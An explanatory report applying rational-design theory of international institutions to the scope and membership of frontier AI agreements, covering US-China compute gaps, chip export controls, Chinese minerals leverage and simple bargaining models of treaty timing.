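# Scope and membership of international agreements on frontier AI

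## What scope and membership mean, and the theory that explains them

In an international agreement on frontier AI, states accept common rules for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and for their development. Negotiators have to decide the agreement's scope, meaning the issues it covers, and its membership, meaning the rules on which states may join, including any separate classes of member.

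A narrow agreement might have two members and deal with one danger. For example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US president Donald Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding did not cover chips, and Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

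A broad agreement would include many states and settle together who may buy advanced chips, who gets access to AI systems, trade rules, and help for poorer countries. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is closer to the broad end, at least in its aims. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its purpose as international cooperation and global governance on AI generally. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) examined the proposed design in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They found that its agenda centred on development and the gap in AI capability between countries, and that membership was open to any sovereign state.

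### The rational design framework

Political scientists were asking why international bodies differ so much long before AI was on the agenda. In one widely cited answer, *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue that states deliberately shape institutions to solve the cooperation problems they face, so differences in design are not random. States fight over design partly because it is hard to undo later. They point out that Japan and Germany played modest roles in the United Nations because they had been unable to reverse the decision of 1944–45 to leave them off the Security Council.

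"The Rational Design of International Institutions" defines institutions as "explicit arrangements, negotiated among international actors, that prescribe, proscribe, and/or authorize behavior". This includes diplomatic immunity, although no organization runs it, but excludes tacit cooperation, such as when two governments each hold back from a dangerous experiment because they expect the other to do the same. The terms may be secret from outsiders as long as the parties know them. The Shenzhen understanding is a borderline case because it is unclear whether the two governments have the same terms in mind. Bessent described a rule about military decisions, while in the Chinese account in Rediff, Xi proposed more loosely that the two countries work together against security risks and keep AI under human control.

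Koremenos and colleagues describe institutions by five features: membership, scope, centralization, control and flexibility. Centralization means that a single body performs important tasks, such as collecting information or judging disputes. Control is how members make collective decisions, especially through voting rules and vetoes. Flexibility is how much the rules can be adjusted. For example, an escape clause excuses a hard-pressed state from a rule but leaves the rest of the arrangement intact, and a sunset provision ends the arrangement unless the members renegotiate it.

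A draft treaty helps distinguish the features. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards such AI as a threat to human survival. They want as many countries as possible to join (membership). The draft limits the computation developers may use in training, restricts some research and controls chip exports (scope). A technical body coordinates the restrictions and their verification (centralization), under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China (control). The parties can change the numerical limits after the treaty takes effect (flexibility).

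Four characteristics of the problem facing states are meant to explain how they choose among such designs.

A *distribution problem* arises when states disagree about which of several mutually acceptable agreements to choose because each agreement favours different states. For example, when Canada and the United States divide the West Coast salmon catch, both know how many fish there are and only have to settle each country's share. There is no distribution problem if all parties prefer the same agreement. The problem is most severe in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains, the other loses.

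An *enforcement problem* is the strength of a state's incentive to break an agreement from which it benefits. Koremenos and colleagues measure it by the least weight that states must put on the future for cooperation to hold. The standard model of repeated cooperation shows what this means. Suppose a state earns R in each period while everyone complies, T in the one period when it cheats, and P in every period after cooperation has collapsed. If δ is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period, the state does better by complying when

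δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the state must value next period's benefit at least half as much as today's. Raising T, the reward for cheating, to 9 raises that requirement to three quarters. The requirement depends on the payoffs of the issue and doesn't measure how patient any particular government is.

*Number* covers how many actors matter to an issue and how unequal they are. *Uncertainty* comes in three kinds. States may be unsure about one another's behaviour, such as whether a rival is secretly training a large model. They may be unsure about the state of the world, such as what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, which Scher and colleagues concede nobody knows. Or they may be unsure about one another's preferences, such as whether a government that proposes a pause fears the technology or hopes to catch up.

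### What the framework assumes

The first assumption is purposeful design. States have goals and beliefs, and they negotiate institutions to advance their joint interests, usually by compromise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the same idea for AI and suggests treating the most important nations as rational actors with quantifiable beliefs about the technology's risks and benefits. Koremenos and colleagues grant that many purposeful designs still fail because states misread their circumstances or make mistakes. A design can also suit the states that wrote it and leave others exposed. The theory mainly describes what states are likely to choose, not what they ought to choose.

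A second assumption is a long "shadow of the future", meaning that states expect to deal with one another often enough, and care enough about later gains, for cooperation to be possible. The theory does not cover crises in which immediate incentives outweigh longer-term ones. A race in which one government expected a decisive and permanent lead in AI might be such a case.

Third, institutions have transaction costs, which are the costs of making and operating an agreement. In an AI treaty, these would include the cost of inspectors but not the income that companies gave up by not training larger models. Finally, states are risk-averse. They prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average value, and they worry about what an institution might later do to them.

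On this account, an institution lasts only if its members also gain from it over the long term. Each state therefore compares a proposed deal with its no-agreement payoff, which is what it expects to get if negotiations fail. A state that expects 5 units of benefit without a treaty will refuse one that brings it 4, even if the same treaty would bring its neighbour 50.

### Six conjectures

From these materials Koremenos and colleagues draw sixteen conjectures, three of them about scope and three about membership.

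| Label | If this increases, other things equal | Expected design |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Differences in interest within a larger group of actors | Wider scope |
| S2 | Severity of the distribution problem | Wider scope |
| S3 | Severity of the enforcement problem | Wider scope |
| M1 | Severity of the enforcement problem | More restrictive membership |
| M2 | Uncertainty about preferences | More restrictive membership |
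| M3 | Severity of the distribution problem | More inclusive membership |

Each conjecture is a prediction about how one design feature changes when one characteristic of the problem changes and everything else stays the same. Under S2, states would tend to bring more issues into an agreement if their conflict over gains grew sharper while the states involved, the temptation to cheat and the uncertainty stayed the same. An agreement with a severe distribution problem may still cover few issues.

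The authors called their statements conjectures because they had not formally derived them, although they cite similar statements that other scholars had proved. The conjectures may also conflict, since some rest on different premises. M1 and M3 give opposite predictions for an issue that has both a severe enforcement problem and a severe distribution problem, as AI may well have. The paper also gives two versions of S1. In the discussion, S1 concerns varied interests among larger numbers of actors, while the summary table shortens this to scope increasing with the number of actors. The longer version is more careful, because even a hundred states have little to trade if they all want the same thing.

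### What counts as one issue

Scope is hard to measure because issues have no natural boundaries. Trade in all commodities could count as one issue, or farm goods and manufactures could count as two. Koremenos and colleagues offer no general rule, but they say the judgement is easier when negotiators bring in matters that they could clearly have handled separately, or that nobody had linked before. Issue linkage means settling two or more such separable issues in one bargain.

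Some issues cannot be settled separately. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, states could not settle jurisdiction over ocean territory without also settling coastal environmental and fishing rights. Similarly, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the scale of AI training and verifies those limits by locating AI chips and monitoring their use. Because the chip tracking serves to verify the training limits, counting it as a second issue would exaggerate the treaty's scope.

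Governments can agree to communicate about AI risks without settling their disputes over chip sales. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to improve communication about AI risks by the time of the Shenzhen summit, but still disagreed about export controls on AI chips.

### Scope, depth and thresholds

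An agreement with broad scope can still have little depth. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth by how much it makes states change their behaviour, compared with how they would behave if there were no treaty. (Political economists often use the word differently, for agreements that reach into domestic social and environmental standards.) In the paper's example, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. One treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. The deepest treaty the two states could sustain in the model, under the threat of permanent retaliation, cuts them by about 37 per cent. Both treaties cover only tariffs, so they have the same scope but different depths.

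Measuring an agreement's depth means guessing what its parties would do without it. However grave the subject, a promise by two armies to keep humans involved in major military decisions has almost no depth if neither intended to let AI make them, but it is a serious constraint if one was about to do so. Scope and depth can also vary within one agreement. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) proposes a framework convention on AI with a wide scope, in which states accept specific obligations only on the issues where their views already converge.

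Lowering a technical threshold makes a treaty deeper, though it can look like a change in scope. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations performed by a computer) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. If the parties lowered the upper limit to 10²³, a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, previously legal under supervision, would become illegal. The treaty would restrict more AI systems and demand more of its members, but it would still cover the same issues.

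The draft's layout reflects this distinction. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I bars the development of capabilities that may lead to superintelligence, and Articles II and IV set the thresholds. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group that also separates the two choices. The group favours an international threshold that experts revisit as algorithms improve and that applies only to four extreme risks. The threshold could therefore change every year while the list of risks stayed fixed.

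### Does a promise of chips widen a safety treaty?

Suppose a treaty limits dangerous training runs, and the states that make advanced chips promise to sell them to every state that signs. One could argue that this promise does not change the treaty's scope, because the treaty exists to limit training and the chip sales are only an incentive to join.

Koremenos and colleagues disagree. Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. The technology was a side payment, a benefit a state receives for accepting a term it would otherwise refuse. They call such payments "clear evidence that scope is being manipulated to facilitate cooperation".

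Their answer is better for chips. Governments can bargain over chip sales without a safety treaty, and a promise to sell commits exporters to a policy they could otherwise change at will. A treaty that includes the promise also covers two subjects and can break down over either.

Some advantages for members still fall outside the rule. A clause that lets members keep running existing AI systems only limits the prohibition, and a later deadline for poorer countries only eases the same obligation. Cash transfers are harder to classify because they add no new policy area, and the nuclear example does not show how to count them.

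The question matters because many AI proposals contain inducements. Scher and colleagues would encourage states to join by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls and tie access to advanced chips to a safety regime. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats risk reduction as the main reason to sign and lists joint research among the other incentives researchers have proposed. Under the convention of Koremenos and colleagues, a treaty that adopted such inducements would be wider in scope than its title suggested.

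Counting compensation for the losers as scope makes S2 easier to confirm, because the prediction that scope widens with conflict over gains then becomes partly true by definition. A fair test has to include agreements in which states eased the conflict within the original issue, and negotiations in which they failed to ease it at all.

### States affected and states admitted

In the theory, "number" is part of the problem, while "membership", which the negotiators choose, is part of the solution. Number includes every actor whose conduct affects the others or who is affected by theirs, whether or not anyone invites it to negotiate. Sulfur from factories in the American Midwest causes acid rain in Canada, so the number for that problem is two countries. Greenhouse gases from the same factories involve many more countries, and that number would stay the same if only two of them signed a treaty.

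An AI agreement can fail if its members do not include all the relevant actors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, they think the next closest developer would catch up, likely in a couple of years.

Membership means both the rule for who may join and the number of countries that have joined. Guey and colleagues sorted fifteen AI governance arrangements partly by their conditions for entry. Some admit states that share certain values, some admit those with certain capabilities, others are regional, and a few are open to all. They placed WAICO in the open group based on its proposed design. Twenty-nine countries signed on the first day, and any later growth would raise that number without changing the entry rule.

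Over time, a choice about members can become a constraint that later negotiators must accept. When an issue came up under the North American Free Trade Agreement, only its three members had a say, even if the issue affected other countries. If WAICO later writes rules for AI, its members at that point will have the say, and the earlier decision about whom to admit will have become part of the problem's "number".

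Koremenos and colleagues use "number" to cover both how many actors there are and how unequal they are, and the two can change in opposite directions. If several more states learned to build frontier AI, the count of important actors would rise while the inequality among them fell. In a footnote to S1, they set aside differences in capability and base the conjecture on differences in what states want. Under S1, then, unequal computing power should widen an agreement's scope only in so far as it gives the states different interests.

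## How unequal the possible members are in compute and capability

The United States has several times as much computing capacity for AI as China, and every other country is far behind both. The size of the American lead depends on whether one counts the chips inside a country, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, late 2025) estimates that the United States "controls" about 75 per cent of global AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. "Controls" is misleading, because the paper's source, Epoch AI, counted chips by location. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, found that clusters in the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025. A cluster in Virginia adds to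 the American share even if a foreign company rents it.

That count also covered only part of the world's chips. A chart by Abecassis and colleagues for October 2025 shows a total of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, more than ten times that number.

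Epoch AI has since published two broader counts. One, summarized in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs and production records to estimate where chips ended up. The other, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), assigns chips to the companies that own them.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Chip clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% |
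| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute supplied since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Leading AI chips, by owner | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |

The five American companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than four times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

The ownership count leaves out compute that China gets through smuggling and renting. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that companies can use clusters remotely, so a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rented about a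 fifth of their compute abroad in November 2026, and about a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese systems as a lower bound.

Estimates of China's share of compute also depend on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data and puts China's share at around 11 per cent of capacity measured in electrical power. Chinese-owned chips evidently do less computation per watt, so inspectors who judged capacity from electricity use would overstate China's share.

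Which states an agreement needs depends on who hosts the compute, who uses it and who controls the supply of chips. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold roughly 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Malaysia can admit inspectors to those sites, the tenants decide what to train there, and the US government decides whether the operators may buy more American-designed chips. Even with a bilateral treaty, the United States and China would need Malaysia's help to inspect the sites.

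### From compute to capability

The best American models are less far ahead of the best Chinese ones than the gap in compute would suggest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States leads by about 6.5 months. The institute estimates that an American advantage of roughly 16 to 1 in training compute would by itself give a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

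A rough calculation suggests that China trails the United States by more in compute than in models. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. The United States has about seven times as much compute located within its borders as China does. If China's stock grew at the global rate, it would reach the present American level in about 20 months. Chinese models lag American ones by perhaps a third of that time.

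The gap looks smaller still on other measures. On Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, the top American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Heffernan reports this as a gap of 2.7 per cent, but the percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. The 39-point difference implies that people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Ordinary users' preferences are also a poor guide to dangerous skills. Heffernan cites a joint American and British assessment which found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, had significantly weaker cyber capabilities than the latest American models. Negotiators of an agreement on cyberattacks would therefore face a wider gap than the Arena scores suggest.

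Little frontier development happens outside the United States and China. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

### Four kinds of inequality

A state with no frontier models may still be able to stop others from building them, so four inequalities need separate treatment. *Capability* is the ability to build and run frontier AI. *Supply-chain control* is the ability to withhold something that others need to build it. *Exposure* is the harm a state could suffer from AI systems developed elsewhere. The *no-agreement payoff* is how well a state would fare without an agreement, which depends partly on the other three.

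Several countries each control part of the AI chip supply chain. American companies design most of the leading chips, and Nvidia's account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. China dominates the production of several minerals that chipmakers use.

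The table places seven possible members on each measure. The entries on exposure and on failed talks are rough judgements.

| State | Capability | Supply-chain control | Exposure | If talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leads | Chip design and export rules; depends on Taiwan for fabrication and on China for some minerals | Large digital economy to attack, but strong defences | Keeps its lead, in a race it may consider dangerous |
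| China | Second, by some months | Minerals; weak in advanced chips and memory | High, chiefly to American systems | Keeps developing AI, with scarce chips |
| Netherlands | Low | Lithography | High, as a small and heavily digital economy | Buys foreign AI or joins a European project |
| Taiwan | Low | Fabrication | Very high, especially to Chinese military AI | Keeps its chip income, under growing military risk |
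| South Korea | Moderate | Memory | High | Keeps its memory income, within American export rules |
| United Arab Emirates | Growing, on imported chips | Energy and capital, but no essential stage of chipmaking | Moderate to high | Buys American chips under licence |
| A low-income state | Almost none | Usually none | Weak defences, though fewer digital systems to attack | Depends on foreign AI or does without |

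Taiwan and South Korea have essential chip factories, but American rules influence which customers those factories serve. After the American export rule of November 2026, TSMC and Samsung began to pause chip shipments to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Baidu, according to a *Financial Times* report that ChinaTalk cites. The Netherlands may face similar pressure over chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would restrict sales of this equipment to China, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

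A country's exposure depends on which danger the agreement addresses. A cyberattack does most damage where hospitals and banks run on networked computers. A pathogen designed with the help of AI could spread to any country, and would probably kill more people where health care is poor. If the danger is an AI system that escapes human control and threatens everyone, as MIRI fears, rich and poor states are about equally exposed, however much computing power they have.

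Abecassis and colleagues describe two bad outcomes for states without frontier AI if nothing changes. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on a supplier that could copy its data, raise prices or cut off service, while a state that avoids those systems falls behind economically and militarily. They argue that middle-sized economies could avoid both outcomes by building frontier models together. Most low-income states have much less to contribute to such a project, so they would fare worse without an agreement than the Netherlands or South Korea, even though none of these states leads in AI.

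### Chips and minerals as leverage

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule on AI chips in foreign data centres. American rules already restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the companies could rent them in third countries. The department had earlier advised that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

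Exporters now need an American licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American chip controls. That is about 750 H100 chips, and the capacity of linked data centres is added together. An operator in Malaysia, for example, also needs American authorization to begin renting computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, even on chips it bought long before.

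The rule also puts pressure on third countries. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for some purchases by American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions among preapproved entities are exempt. The Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on a country that tolerates evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

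To measure what Washington gains from the rule, ChinaTalk modelled how much later Chinese companies will reach a given level of compute. By the end of 2028, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay, so the headline estimate of six months corresponds to stopping roughly half. The real effect could be much smaller. The rule exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show users of shops and social media, and it did not initially cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it firmly. The delay in capability would probably be shorter than the delay in compute because Chinese companies can still distil American models.

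China's main counterweight is minerals. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after Washington widened its chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Exporters still need general licences and may not supply American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

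China already used this kind of leverage in the 2025 trade war, when its export controls helped push Washington to back down, according to The Straits Times. American data centres also need electricity, and Semafor's *China's green energy exports to US grow* reports rising American imports of Chinese batteries and energy equipment. Beijing responded to the chip rule within a day by threatening countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

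Each side weakens its own leverage by using it. On the day of the Chinese threat, Trump was in Manila promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their reliance on any single supplier of critical minerals. Chip controls likewise give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, the country's leading AI chipmaker. In the short run, however, China seems to have more to lose from an interruption in chip supplies. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

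### How unequal compute changes what states want

The compute figures support the choice of Koremenos and colleagues to base conjecture S1 on differing interests rather than capabilities. In the October 2025 chart by Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China 231,000 and the other six G7 countries together 79,000. The United States therefore has about 14 times as much compute as its G7 partners combined and about 5 times as much as China, but its interests in AI conflict more sharply with China's. If unequal compute alone widened scope, an agreement within the G7 should cover more issues than one between the United States and China, and S1 gives no reason to expect that.

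A shortage of compute can itself create differing interests. Suppose a leader and a follower would each gain from limiting dangerous training. If a batch of chips is worth 4 units to each of them, selling it creates no joint gain, and they have little reason to add chips to the talks. But suppose the follower is so short of compute that the batch is worth 7 units to it, while the leader has plenty and would lose only 2 by selling it. The sale would then create 5 units of joint gain, which gives them a reason to include chips in the bargain. The inequality makes the two states value the same chips differently, as the conjecture requires.

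The effect reverses if the leader fears the buyer. A government that expects the chips to strengthen a rival's army might put its loss at 9, which is more than the follower would pay. According to Head Topics, China's public account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls. This omission fits a case in which both sides have much to trade and at least one considers the trade dangerous, but it is weak evidence, because governments may discuss in private what they leave out of public statements.

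Unequal compute can also widen an agreement's scope by leaving some members more exposed than others. A state that cannot build frontier AI cannot deter an AI-enabled attack by threatening to respond in kind, and it may lack the tools to defend itself. It has reason to ask for warnings of serious incidents or help with cyber defence, while the leader mainly wants to keep its models from being stolen or copied. If these demands differ enough, the agreement expands to cover more issues. This does not happen when every member fears the same accident equally and wants the same remedy.

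Unequal compute also affects how well each state would do without an agreement. A state with most of the world's chips can expect to do fairly well alone, so it can demand more in return for signing or refuse to discuss some issues at all. Other factors matter too. Failed talks would look much worse to the United States if its leaders believed that the AI race was likely to end in catastrophe. Taiwan has few models of its own, but its income from making chips does not depend on an AI treaty.

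### What a changing gap does to the wish to sign

The compute gap has grown recently. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of newly supplied compute at 60 to 63 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI attributes the 2028 figure to Nvidia's advantage in memory, since Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get about 9 times as much computation from each gigabyte.

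American export policy could quickly narrow the gap in compute. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once better chips exist. The gap between models is less stable than the gap in hardware. Heffernan reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came within 5 Arena points of the American leader in February 2025, before the gap widened again.

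A small calculation shows why such movements affect the timing of an agreement. Suppose a treaty would produce benefits worth 12 units in total, and that without it the leader expects 6 and the follower 2. The treaty then adds 4 units, and if they split that gain equally, the leader ends up with 8 and the follower with 4.

Suppose both expect the gap to narrow, so that next year's no-agreement payoffs will be 5 for the leader and 3 for the follower. The same rule will then give the leader 7 and the follower 5, so the leader wants to sign now and the follower wants to wait. If both instead expect the gap to widen, with no-agreement payoffs of 7 and 1, a later treaty would give the leader 9 and the follower 3, so the leader wants to wait and the follower wants to sign now.

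Agreement is hardest when each side believes its position will improve with time. The leader then expects 9 units from waiting and the follower expects 5, together more than the treaty is worth. Both therefore wait, although at least one of them must be wrong. Each side has some evidence for its belief. American officials can point to their growing share of compute, and Chinese officials to models that stay close behind with far fewer chips. The danger of delay makes agreement easier. In this example, both states would prefer to sign at once if each expected accidents or attacks during a year without a treaty to reduce its payoff by more than 1 unit.

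The calculation depends on the terms lasting. If members could renegotiate every year, signing early would not settle the terms for long, and a state whose position was improving would have less reason to delay signing.

Some observers see China as under pressure to settle. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) that things could get worse for China and that it needs to stop the spiral of export controls. Yet Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban by only two months, until shortly after the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. It can therefore restore the ban soon if Washington enforces the chip rule strictly.

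## What the members would fight over

Two governments can both want an AI treaty but disagree about its terms. Koremenos and colleagues measure the severity of this distribution problem by how much more each state would gain from its own preferred agreement than from the other side's. A government that would gain 4 units from its preferred rule has little to fight over if its rival's rule would bring it 3, but a lot if that rule would bring it only 1.

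Even if inspectors could immediately detect every violation of a limit on AI training, the states would still have to agree how high to set the limit. In the ozone negotiations, governments had to choose targets for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals, although the cuts cost some countries much more than others, and then enforce those targets. Whether agreeing on terms or preventing cheating is the bigger problem varies by issue. Where a surprise attack could paralyse an opponent, Koremenos and colleagues expect the fear of cheating to far outweigh any dispute over how many weapons each side keeps. In the last three rounds of world trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the critical question was who would make which concessions.

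A distribution problem also differs from uncertainty about results. When Japan and the United States worked together on missile defence, they did not know whether the research would succeed, but they knew both would share fully in the findings. An AI treaty is likely to involve both difficulties, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and a limit at any scale would burden some states more than others.

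### Three grades of conflict

In simple games, the conflict can range from none to total. Each pair in the table lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| Game | Both adopt rule A | Both adopt rule B | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Zero-sum | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two governments that need a common format for reporting AI accidents, and do not care which one they use, face a pure coordination problem. If each prefers the format its own companies already follow, they are playing Battle of the Sexes, named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The conflict grows as the gap widens between what each government gains from its preferred format and what it gains from the other.

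A zero-sum game is the extreme case of conflict, because every rule leaves one state worse off than no agreement, and that state refuses. States dividing a fixed benefit have more room to agree. Each extra salmon for Canada is one fewer for the United States, but both may prefer almost any division to fishing without limits.

Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), found that conflicts over international communications were typically of the middle grade. Governments disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements where no state can gain more unless another gets less. The outcome depended on power. States created no common rules for radio broadcasting or satellite observation of the Earth, because power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. They did create rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where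 no state could settle the conflict alone, and those rules changed as power shifted.

On Krasner's account, the United States would have little reason to accept common rules on chip exports, which it can largely control by itself, but more reason to accept them on dangerous training runs, because it cannot stop Chinese developers alone. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used games of this sort to argue more broadly that power shapes social rules more than most economists think.

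### A freeze or a common ceiling

Suppose two states, a leader and a follower, are considering two rules. A freeze would hold each state at its present level of compute. A common ceiling would cap both near the leader's present level, so the follower could catch up.

| Rule | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 4 | 1 |
| Common ceiling | 1 | 4 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Both states prefer either rule to failure, but each would gain 3 units more from the rule it favours than from the other. Better inspection would not settle which rule to adopt. An appeal to equal treatment would not settle it either, because the freeze requires both states to stop growing and the ceiling sets the same limit for both.

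If the freeze were instead worth 6 to the leader and −1 to the follower, perhaps because the follower expects to depend on foreign AI permanently, the total would still be 5, but the follower would refuse because it does better without a treaty. If these are the only two rules on offer, the change hurts the leader, which must now choose between the ceiling, worth 1, and no treaty, worth 0, unless it can compensate the follower on another issue.

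The leader's prospects if talks fail matter just as much. If it expected 2 units, it would refuse the ceiling as well. No rule would then be acceptable to both, although either rule would produce 5 units in total and failure would produce only 2.

In the original case, it seems easy for the states to compromise by letting the follower climb part of the way, for 2.5 units each. Explaining why they might not do so requires looking at how bargaining unfolds over time.

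### Why a lasting treaty is harder to settle

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every treaty involves a coordination problem followed by a cheating problem. Political scientists used to sort international problems into one type or the other. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then must keep it despite temptations to cheat. Both go without the benefits of agreement while they bargain, and the state that gives in first gets the worse deal.

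The freeze-or-ceiling example shows what follows. Treat the original payoffs as annual, and let each state discount the future at a rate r. Winning the dispute brings 3 extra units a year indefinitely, which is worth 3/r today. Holding out costs 1 unit a year, the value of the worse rule. If h is the rate per year at which the rival is likely to give in, a state is indifferent between conceding and waiting when

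h × 3/r = 1, so h = r/3.

Since either state may concede, the expected wait is 1/(2h), or 3/(2r) years. That is 3 years at a discount rate of 50 per cent a year and 15 years at 10 per cent. Patience makes a treaty easier to enforce, but it also gives states more reason to fight over the terms.

The fifteen-year wait comes from invented payoffs and the model's slowest equilibrium. In other equilibria of the same game, one side gives in at once. The wait is also shorter when the stakes are smaller. In Fearon's illustration, where winning is only 20 per cent better than losing, states that discount future payoffs by 10 per cent a year settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

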